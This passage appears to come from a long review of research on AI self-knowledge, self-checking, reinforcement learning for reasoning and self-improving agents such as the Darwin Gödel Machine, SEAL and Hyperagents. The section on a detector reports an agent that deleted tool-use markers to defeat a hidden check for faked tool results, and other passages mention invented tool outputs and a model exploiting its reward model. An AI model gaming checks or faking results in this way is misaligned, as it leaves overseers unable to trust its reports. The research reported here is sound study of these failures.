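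Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's predictions about itself with the behaviour of all the others. The predictions correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models. If the predictions had relied on private information about each model, the first correlation should have been clearly higher. The predictions seem instead to come from a general theory of how AI assistants behave, which the models probably learned from text about AI assistants.

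Models also made more favourable predictions when they applied the theory to themselves. For behaviours where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

The twelve entries included three large models, each tested with reasoning off and with reasoning on at a low setting. Reasoning left their descriptions of themselves largely unchanged. When the models could read the exact questions, reasoning improved two of the three models' predictions about themselves, but it also improved their predictions about AI agents in general. Reasoning seems to have helped them work out what the questions would lead any assistant to do. A higher setting might have had a different effect.

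In some of the evaluations, the models were too similar for self-knowledge to help much. For example, they all found much the same subjects hard, so a general theory was enough to predict which ones. Behaviour differed far more between models in two tests of whether agents follow the policies set for them. Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour better than asking about agents in general, but other models' answers about themselves predicted it at least about as well. A lack of differences between models is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

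The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their own behaviour with the same general theories an observer would use, rather than by observing their own thinking. If they are right, general intelligence doesn't require accurate introspection, and a model that introspects poorly could still be generally intelligent. But poor introspection would weaken the case for trusting the model's recommendations about itself.

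Such recommendations were better when models saw measurements of their own past behaviour, with the correlation rising from 0.04 to 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, an outside model, reached 0.28 with the same records. A system that logs its errors could therefore give its developers useful recommendations, though another model might make better ones from the same log.

Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on its own record can teach it to predict a particular behaviour, but also changes that behaviour. The model is then partly describing what it was like before the training.

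### Judging research ideas without an answer key

Thinking up strategies and keeping the good ones often means choosing before any results are available. Researchers, for example, must decide which project is worth several months of work, and they can't check that decision the way they could check a logical formula.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the benchmark's 92 pairs of proposals from questions based mostly on real projects. Most of the models tested are therefore judging proposals they didn't write, which is easier in one respect than judging their own, because they can't be biased toward their own work.

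Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. They worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one at least two points above the other. Researchers who had not joined that discussion agreed with the resulting choices an estimated 77% of the time.

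The models scored between about 41% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, scoring 48% with little reasoning and 60% with the most it was allowed. Luck could explain the scores of all the other leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which was judging proposals it had written.

Fable 5's lead is also less secure than it looks. If the 19 models on the main chart had all guessed at random on every pair, the best of them would typically have scored about 60%. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score, which is some evidence against luck, and raised it by the same amount, from 46% to 58%, when the model had to score one proposal at a time. But later models have not improved on Fable 5's result. Anthropic's Opus 5, for example, scored within the range of chance.

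Each proposal answered a question, such as how to find weaknesses that existing safety tests miss. Some of the errors occurred because the models focused on how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. They did this when both proposals in a pair answered the same question, and removing the question raised their accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 scored 69%. Reversing the order of presentation could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. These faults in judgement are narrower than an inability to recognise good research, and developers may be able to train them away.

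Readers of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* questioned the comparison with people. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance, and the models had no such discussion. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals. Another reader estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. The labels also record people's preferences rather than whether the projects would have succeeded, so a model that disagreed with them may sometimes have been right.

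A model's judgement can depend heavily on the prompt. *SoundnessBench* (2026) gave models research proposals that experts had classed as sound or unsound. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 accepted every sound proposal but rejected only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it rejected 55.6% of the unsound proposals and still accepted 74.4% of the sound ones. Rejections rose by about 50 points for unsound proposals and about 26 for sound ones, so the new prompt did more than make the model harsher. The model had some ability to tell the two apart that the standard prompt didn't show, but a person had to find a prompt that did.

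## Experiments that build checking and search into reasoning

In most of the experiments so far, a model reviewed a finished answer or proposal. Researchers have also made checking part of how a model reaches its answer, first with software that runs a search around the model, and later by training models to search and check within their own chain-of-thought.

### Search over written thoughts

In the Game of 24, a player has to make 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number once. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). A chain of thought that begins with 4 + 9 = 13 has already failed, because no combination of 10, 13 and 13 makes 24. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that about 60% of GPT-4's chains failed at the first step.

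The researchers' program lets GPT-4 abandon a bad start. It divides each game into three steps, each of which combines two of the remaining numbers. The program prompts GPT-4 to propose several possible steps. It then prompts GPT-4 three times per proposal to rate the chance that the numbers left over can make 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program keeps the five partial solutions with the best ratings and repeats the process from there.

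With this search, GPT-4 solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games, compared with 4% using a single chain-of-thought. It solved 45% when the program kept only one partial solution at each step. The researchers also had GPT-4 write 100 separate chains for each game and counted the game as solved if any chain was right, which is equivalent to having a perfect judge choose the final answer. This method solved only 49%, so extra attempts alone do not explain the improvement, and GPT-4's ratings of unfinished solutions were useful despite being imperfect.

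People still chose the size of a step, wrote the instructions for rating one, and set the number of partial solutions to keep. They had to make these choices again for each new task, since a step in a crossword is a word, while a step in an essay might be a whole plan.

### Training on reasoning that reached the right answer

Tree of Thoughts does not change the model's weights, so the next game requires just as much searching. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had already found a way to train a model on its own successes:

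1. The model sees a few worked examples, then writes reasoning and an answer for each question in a large set.
2. Software compares the answers with an answer key and keeps the reasoning that led to right ones.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the software reveals the answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it. If the model succeeds, the software keeps the reasoning and removes the hint.
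4. The researchers train a fresh copy of the original model on everything they kept, and that copy begins the next round.

Without the third step, the loop would stall, because a model that trains only on its successes learns nothing from the questions it can't yet answer.

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. It scored 72.5% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, close to the 73.0% scored by a model 30 times larger that had also been trained for the test. In addition, it started below 1% accuracy on two-digit sums, and after 16 rounds of training it reached 89.5% on sums of numbers with up to five digits.

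This experiment used an answer key, not the model, to check the answers, and nothing checked the reasoning. Each common-sense question has five options, so bad reasoning followed by a lucky guess could end up in the training data. *EpiCaR* (2026) states that this kind of training often makes calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, much worse. A model can therefore get worse at recognising when it is wrong even as it gets better at answering questions.

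### The argument that models must learn to search

STaR trains a model to write more of the kind of reasoning it already writes, which tends to resemble the finished solutions in its training text. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) argues that imitating finished solutions is the wrong approach to hard problems because those solutions leave out how people found them.

A textbook solution to the counting problem from the opening example would read 333 + 200 − 66 = 467, leaving out the wrong total of 533, the trial on the numbers from 1 to 15, and the discovery that 15 belongs to both groups. A model trained only on such solutions has to account for the overlap from the start. The paper proposes training models on the whole search, including false starts, checks and returns to earlier steps, and calls this record a "Meta Chain-of-Thought". The model would then carry out the search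 within a single text, without an outside program such as Tree of Thoughts to direct it.

The argument is persuasive about what textbooks omit, but people rarely write down their searches, so researchers would have to produce most of the examples with search programs. A model trained on these examples might copy the appearance of backtracking without learning when to backtrack.

### DeepSeek-R1 and reinforcement learning

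DeepSeek trained a model to search without giving it searches to copy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the model, R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning, a type of training that makes rewarded outputs more likely. R1-Zero wrote 16 responses to each question. Software rewarded the correct ones, checking mathematics against an answer key and programs against test cases. It also gave a separate reward, with the same weight, for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places.

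The training algorithm compares each response's reward, *r*, with those of the other responses to the same question:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

If all 16 responses follow the required format and 4 of the answers are right, each right one gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes every word of the right responses more likely and every word of the wrong ones less likely. If only one answer is right, its score is +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, their scores don't differ, so the model has nothing to learn from. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) identifies this as one of two basic limits of the method. The other is that every step in a response gets the same score, so training also reinforces any useless steps that came before a right answer.

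During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American math contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Its responses grew to hundreds or thousands of words and word-parts, and it increasingly checked its results and tried other approaches. In one example, it reached a complicated fourth-degree equation, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and went back to the original equation. It then began by squaring both sides, as it had the first time, so the passage is a better example of backtracking than of insight.

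DeepSeek never directly rewarded R1-Zero for checking its work. The model came to check more often because responses that included checking were more likely to end in a right answer. This is close to the process in the original argument about general intelligence, in which a mind tries strategies and keeps the ones that succeed. But here the training algorithm, not the model, selected the strategies, using an answer key to determine which had succeeded.

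R1-Zero may not have developed these habits from scratch either. DeepSeek acknowledges that the underlying model was pre-trained on text that included a great deal of mathematics and code, and many answers written by OpenAI's models. Some of that text probably showed people or models checking their work.

### How much a verifier adds

A verifier that makes few mistakes can still leave a system with mostly wrong answers. Let *p* be the share of a model's answers that are right. If the verifier accepts a share *s* of the right answers and a share *e* of the wrong ones, an accepted answer is right with probability

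ps / (ps + (1 − p)e).

Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the model writes 1,000 answers. If 200 are right, the verifier accepts 180 of them and 80 wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted answers are right. If only 10 are right, it accepts 9 of them and 99 wrong ones, so 8% of the accepted answers are right.

| Right before checking | Right among accepted answers | Gain in percentage points |
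|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 7 |
| 5% | 32% | 27 |
| 20% | 69% | 49 |
| 25% | 75% | 50 |
| 50% | 90% | 40 |
| 95% | 99% | 4 |

This verifier helps most when the model is right about a quarter of the time. When right answers are rare, the verifier has to be far more accurate. One that accepted only 1 in 10,000 wrong answers would raise a model's accuracy from 1% to 99%, which is why formal proof checkers are so valuable on hard problems.

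Checking twice is another option. If a second check were as good as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would raise the 8% to 45%. A model checking its own work will probably repeat some mistakes from the first check, so the real improvement would be smaller.

### When filtering its own answers helps a model

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much models gain from checking their own answers. A model wrote 128 answers to each question, judged every one, and kept those it rated highly. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers it kept minus the accuracy of all its answers. If filtering raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gap is 5 percentage points. The researchers also calculated a relative gap, the share of the possible improvement that filtering achieves. Here it is 5 of a possible 20 percentage points, or a quarter.

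Filtering did not help the smallest models with school mathematics, even though they answered some of the questions correctly. With the more reliable ways of judging, the relative gap grew as models were pre-trained with more computing. Judgement therefore seems to improve along with a model's other abilities.

The benefit also depended on the task. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion weights, answered 41% of a set of factual questions correctly, and filtering changed this by less than one percentage point. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 9% to 26%. Smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing on these puzzles, which suggests that a model can fail at checking even when the check only requires looking for repeated numbers.

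Song and colleagues then trained models on the answers they had kept and repeated the process. Within two or three rounds the gap fell almost to zero in both large and small models. The models became more likely to answer correctly on a single attempt, but when given many attempts, they got fewer questions right at least once. The researchers suggest that the models rejected some rare right answers and settled on wrong ones. Each round's gain was much smaller than the one before, so r in the sum a / (1 − r) was well below 1. Larger models might keep improving for more rounds, but nothing in these experiments suggests that size alone prevents the gains from running out.

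### Training models to correct and check themselves

The models in those experiments used whatever judgement they already had. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, by Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), describes an attempt to train that judgement directly. The researchers began with a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash whose accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it made a second attempt. Training on examples of successful corrections was not enough, because models tended to learn to change their first answers very little.

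The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage rewarded good second attempts while keeping first attempts close to what the original model would have written. The second stage rewarded both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse. Afterwards the model scored 60.0% on its first attempt and 64.4% on its second. This was intrinsic self-correction, because the model had no outside feedback during the test, but it had learned the skill in training that used an answer key.

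An answer key is of little use for proofs, because the reasoning itself has to be judged. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a model to grade proofs, starting from grades given by experts. The grader could give a flawed proof the right low grade but cite a flaw that wasn't there, so DeepSeek added a check on whether the reported flaws were real. It then trained a model to write proofs and grade them, rewarding both good proofs and accurate grades. A flawed proof earned a higher reward if the model's own grade reflected the flaw than if the model graded the proof as correct.

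With many attempts and rounds of checking, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very hard contest for university students. Finding a gap in a long proof requires following the argument, so this is much stronger evidence of self-evaluation than reviewing multiple-choice answers, although mathematicians still supplied the standard for a good proof.

### Whether training creates reasoning or draws it out

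In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use old ones more often. They compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts.

The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

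A hypothetical example shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 1% of attempts, which gives it a 92% chance of solving each one within 256 attempts. Training then raises its success rate on the first problem to 60% and lowers it on the second to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 1% to 30%, but the trained model can solve only one of the two problems, however many attempts it makes.

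A model given many attempts can also reach a right answer by guessing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain-of-thought are correct, and argues that training with verifiable rewards promotes correct reasoning. Yue and colleagues had checked some chains by hand and found that, for 24 of 25 school problems a base model rarely solved, at least one right answer came from sound reasoning. Guessing cannot explain those successes, but the sample was small and the problems were fairly easy.

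If the ability is already in the base model, better sampling should bring it out without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) repeatedly rewrote part of a response from a randomly chosen point and usually kept the version to which the base model gave a higher probability. This method approximates raising each response's probability to the fourth power, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. It uses no answer key and scores responses only by the model's own probabilities.

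On competition mathematics, the method raised the score of one model with 7 billion weights from 49.6% to 74.8%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 78.5%. On programming, the method scored 57.3%, compared with 53.7% for a version of the model trained on mathematics. It required nearly nine times as much text. A standard setting that favours likely words raised the mathematics score to 69.0% on its own, so much of the gain came from sampling less randomly.

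The method did not work as well on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried it on a newer 4-billion-weight model and found no consistent gain on AIME problems. Reinforcement learning had raised the same model's accuracy on 120 of these problems from 10.0% to 19.3%.

They then let the base model write the responses but substituted the trained model's first choice of word or word-part wherever it differed from the base model's. This happened at only about 4% of positions, yet it raised accuracy to 18.4%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the gain from training. Making the base model begin with "Alright" produced 35% of the gain. Inserting words such as "Wait" according to fixed rules did not reproduce the rest, so the trained model's choices depended on the problem in ways the rules did not capture.

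In one example, the base model counts two families of solutions and misses the overlap between them. The trained model checks for overlap and gets the right answer. The base model could do this check but had not learned when to do it. This supports the view that training draws out existing abilities, although knowing when to check is a large part of judging one's own reasoning.

Making a rare solution common improves what a model can do alone, even if the base model could already produce it. When a base model solves a problem only once in 100 attempts, nobody can reliably pick out the right answer without an answer key. With the verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, only about 8% of the accepted answers would be right. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that recent base models can solve difficult problems without worked examples, though sometimes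 only rarely.

Making existing skills more reliable may also let a model solve new problems. Suppose a problem requires three steps, and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so a group of 16 responses will almost never contain a correct one to learn from. If training on easier problems raised its success rate on each step to 80%, it would solve the whole problem 51% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) defends a version of this idea, in which training on problems in a suitable order takes a model beyond what its base model can do.

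Experiments on combining skills have given mixed results:

- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle like the Game of 24 with varying amounts of numbers. Trained models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and find solutions with new structures, but some structures remained difficult.
- *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-weight model scored 69%, compared with 40% after training on single problems.
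- In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen examples of two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts. A model that knew the separate skills but had seen no combinations did not improve at all.
- *OMEGA* (2025) found strong gains on practised skills, but accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

*Line Goes Up?* (2025) objects that reasoning models learn heuristics for familiar kinds of problems rather than a general ability to reason. The OMEGA results support this, but the results on longer chains weaken it, because a heuristic for solving two linked problems would be of limited use on five unless it captured something general about linking them. On present evidence, reinforcement learning can extend a way of reasoning that a model has at least begun to use, but is much less reliable at producing one that is new to it. Most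 of these experiments used small models and short training runs, so they do not establish a limit for the largest systems.

Learning from a stronger model's outputs is a more dependable way for a model to acquire new reasoning. Yue and colleagues found that a small model trained on R1's chains-of-thought solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested. But the new reasoning came from R1, so this result does not show that a model can produce it alone.

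### What carries over to tasks without a checker

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls reinforcement learning with checkable answers "fundamentally constrained" to tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming. Developers can apply this training only where software can check the answer, but its effects can spread to other tasks.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of a 4-billion-weight model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on mathematics with an answer key. Another was trained on open-ended conversation with a reward model, a separate network trained on people's preferences to score responses. The chat column shows how often each copy's responses beat a reference model's, as a percentage adjusted for length.

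| Training | Competition mathematics | Programming | Open-ended chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics with an answer key | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Mathematics practice improved programming by 24 percentage points, although the prompts contained almost no programming. It also improved chat, but only about half as much as chat practice did. Training on many more questions with checkable answers from other subjects did not close that gap.

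Surprisingly, chat practice improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics practice did. Most of the gains in mathematics and programming appeared after training on only 1,000 prompts, which is too few to teach much of either subject. Both findings suggest that the training mainly drew out abilities the base model already had. Mathematics practice was still slightly better for the hardest contest problems. Another language model judged the chat responses, so the chat scores measure how appealing a response is more than how sound its reasoning is.

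These experiments are therefore evidence of transfer from mathematics to programming, where answers are also clearly right or wrong. They give much less reason to expect that a model trained this way will judge a research plan well. The best model on the TASTE benchmark agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs of proposals. If 20% of a set of plans were good, a verifier that accepted 60% of the good plans and 40% of the bad ones would leave a set in which 27% were good.

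Developers can train a reward model to act as the checker, but its error rate may change during training. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more common, including bad ones that the reward model scores too highly. If a verifier that once accepted 10% of wrong answers comes to accept 50%, the 69% in the earlier calculation falls to 31%. DeepSeek ran into this problem when it adapted R1-Zero's method to train R1, which also had to write well and hold conversations. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because the model learned to exploit the reward model with longer training.

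## Experiments with systems that change their own code or weights

In the training experiments, people wrote the software that selected good answers and adjusted the weights, and the model had no control over it. Other researchers have let models do part of this work by rewriting the scaffold around them, writing their own training data, or designing the training of a different model. These systems differ in what they can change and in who or what proposes and scores each change.

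### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible for most practical changes. For example, a tool that runs tests would probably help a coding agent, but the effect depends on how well the agent's model uses it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with an experiment in which the system changes its code and software measures the result.

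The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small scaffold. The scaffold has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round has four steps:

1. Software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring but gives every agent some chance.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
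3. The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and adds the feature to a copy of its code.
4. Software tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

In the notation A = (θ, Σ), the system changes the scaffold Σ but not the weights θ. The tests, the archive and the rule for picking parents also stay fixed.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks in existing Python projects, up from 20% for the first agent. A separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, raised the score on the full test from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gained mundane features that let them view part of a file, replace one passage without overwriting the rest, and make several attempts and have a model pick the best. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

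Most of this gain did not depend on improved agents making the next improvement. When the starting agent made every change, the best score on SWE-bench was 39%, which accounts for 19 of the 30 percentage points. The full system gained 11 points more, which suggests that better coding agents are also better at improving agents. The difference on Polyglot was similar. In the full system, 51% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 33% when the starting agent made every change.

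The archive mattered even more. Without it, each working agent replaced the one before, and the best score was only 23%. The full system's best agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, so a rule of keeping only improvements would have discarded them. A version that always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent reached 39.7%. Keeping some agents that had not succeeded yet therefore helped, whereas the mind in the original argument about general intelligence keeps the strategies that succeed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system that Ren and colleagues describe, extends this idea by guiding its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

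The improvements carried over to other programming tasks, though unevenly. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, while the best Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved scaffold raised its SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5%, but its Polyglot score by only 1.2 points. The researchers count both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the second is very weak.

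### An agent that disabled the detector

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to reduce a fault in its own model, Claude. When the text became very long, Claude sometimes wrote as if it had used a tool and invented the results, such as a list of passed tests. The scaffold added special markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. A hidden program looked for copies of those markers in the model's own text, which would reveal that it had faked using a tool.

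One agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage. It had removed the markers from the log, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector found nothing even though the fault remained. An agent from another lineage scored 1.67 by making real progress on the problem.

EURISKO had also gamed its score, so Lenat protected part of the program from its heuristics. Zhang and colleagues found that gaming was less common when they hid the detector, but even then the agents could edit the markers it relied on. A verifier is therefore secure only if the system cannot change the evidence the verifier receives.

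### SEAL

The Darwin Gödel Machine leaves its model's weights unchanged. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method that lets a model change its weights by writing its own training data. The paper compares this to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam because the notes are easier to learn from than the lecture.

SEAL has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. Software trains a copy of the model on the passage and the list, then tests the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the text. In the outer loop, the model writes five lists for each of 50 passages. Software then trains it to write lists like those that produced the best-performing copies.

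The model, which has 7 billion weights, answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training on the passages. Training on a passage alone raised this to only 33.5%, while training on the passage and the model's own lists raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of the outer loop, training with the model's lists raised the score to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% achieved with lists written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Further rounds brought smaller and smaller gains.

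In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion weights prepared for visual puzzles by choosing from a menu of options, such as rotating the example grids or training for longer. Its choices led to a correct answer 20% of the time at first and 72.5% of the time after the outer loop (29 of 40 attempts, with five attempts on each of eight puzzles). A set-up chosen by people scored 100%, but the researchers had selected only puzzles that the model could solve with a suitable set-up.

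In SEAL, the model proposes changes to itself but does not judge them. The changes are scored against an answer key, so every passage needs questions with known answers, and the model cannot learn this way from texts that lack them. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a model could in principle write any program for changing itself, but SEAL limits it to training data and a few settings, which a fixed procedure then applies. Scoring one proposal takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires training and testing a whole model.

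Zweiger and colleagues also found that when they used SEAL to train a model on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell. A model that stored a better method in its weights would not have to work it out again in each conversation, but the update may overwrite something else the model had learned.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic metacognition

Both systems leave people in control of much of the learning. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, argue that this limits how far such systems can go. Metacognition usually means thinking about one's own thinking, and they apply it to learning. They divide it into three parts:

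- Metacognitive knowledge is an understanding of one's abilities, the demands of a task and the available ways of learning.
- Metacognitive planning means deciding what to learn and how.
- Metacognitive evaluation means checking whether the learning worked and using the result to plan better.

In the counting example, the model's note that it tends to count overlapping groups twice is metacognitive knowledge, if it is true. The request for more problems of that type is planning. The model gets no feedback on whether the extra problems help, so evaluation is missing.

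Metacognition is intrinsic when the agent decides what and how to learn as it goes, and extrinsic when people or a fixed program decide. STaR, which trains a model on reasoning that led to right answers, is almost entirely extrinsic. It never assesses the model's weaknesses or considers another way of learning. Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, keeps track of its skills and chooses what to learn next. It did better when it chose its own goals than when it followed a sequence designed by an expert. But it always learns the same way, by writing short programs and storing the ones that work.

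Liu and van der Schaar found that few if any self-improving agents revise the fixed loops that people design for them. They expect that such loops may fail when the subject changes or the agent improves. A method that depends on an answer key, for example, does not suit physical skills. For the second case, they cite the shrinking benefit that Song and colleagues measured when models filtered their own answers.

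They acknowledge that the advantage of intrinsic control still needs systematic testing. They suggest that people and agents share the work, perhaps with people setting the goals and limits, because an agent left to handle everything might get stuck in unproductive learning or develop aims that conflict with human values.

### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine could improve itself using a fixed procedure for proposing changes because its task was programming, and an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing its own code. Progress at other tasks, such as writing poetry, may not have this effect. In *Hyperagents*, a project at Meta, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this dependence on programming by letting the system revise the procedure too.

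A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent carries out tasks, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. A separate agent for improving the meta agent would itself have needed an improver.

In the first version, the task agent called a language model once and returned the response. The meta agent received the instruction "Modify any part of the codebase", along with the earlier results and the number of rounds left. The system could change its prompts, tools, memory and control flow. It could not change the language model, the tasks, the scoring or the number of rounds, and in the main experiments it could not change how software picked the parents.

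In one experiment, hyperagents worked on two tasks at once for 100 rounds. They had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The robot learned to walk during development, but the final test required a new reward function that would get its body as high as possible. A function that directly rewards height produces a robot that stands still and tall, but the evolved agents almost always wrote functions that taught it to jump.

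Over five runs, the median accuracy on unseen papers rose from zero to 71%, and the robot score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. The starting agent scored zero on papers only because it gave its predictions in the wrong format, so the rise in accuracy overstates the improvement. One later agent accepted 99% of papers and still judged 49% correctly, so an agent can score about half by using the right format alone. A reviewing agent designed by people scored 63%, which is a better baseline than zero.

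When the starting meta agent made all the changes, the medians were zero for papers and 0.213 for the robot, both significantly worse. Zhang and colleagues also adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine to the new tasks by hand. This version reached 59% for papers and 0.348 for the robot, and the hyperagents' lead over it was not statistically significant. Letting the system revise its own procedure therefore worked about as well as having a skilled person revise it.

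To track their own progress, the hyperagents added a record of scores, a memory for notes and a warning for lopsided predictions. In one run, a hyperagent noted that its latest version accepted 94% of papers and that accuracy had fallen to 52%. It attributed this to an overcorrection in the previous version and proposed stricter grounds for rejection. The note is metacognitive evaluation in Liu and van der Schaar's sense because it concerns the effect of an earlier improvement.

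### Whether skill at improving carries over

The experiment most relevant to general intelligence tested whether this skill applied to a new subject. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had worked on papers and robots and had them improve an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the meta agents fixed so that the experiment measured only what those agents had already learned.

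The median accuracy of the best grader rose from zero to 63% in 50 rounds, but stayed at zero with the original meta agent. Transferring only the experienced meta agent produced a gain of 62 percentage points, while transferring only the task agent produced a gain of 10. Most of what transferred was therefore skill at improving agents, which is much closer to the ability in the original argument than a better programming score is.

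The zeros again reflect answers in the wrong format, so part of this skill was getting an agent to produce usable output. The advantage also shrank with time. After 200 rounds of revising themselves, new hyperagents without earlier experience reached 61% on grading, compared with 64% for those that had it. This difference was not statistically significant, so experience seems to have sped up improvement more than it raised the achievable score.

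A run of 100 rounds on papers and robots used about 84 million tokens, and improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds. The gains eventually shrank, as they would if *r* were below 1 in the sum a / (1 − r). Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement, and suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may have caused the plateau.

They tried once to loosen those limits by letting hyperagents rewrite the rule for picking parents. In every run, the system rediscovered a standard way of balancing promising options against little-tried ones. Its average score over the two tasks was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the human-written rule, though these differences could be due to chance.

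### AI agents that design training for other models

An agent can also devise changes to a model other than itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

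Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposed a training method and wrote the code. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts such as using test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. Training took about 30 minutes on one chip, and then separate software scored the model.

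For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

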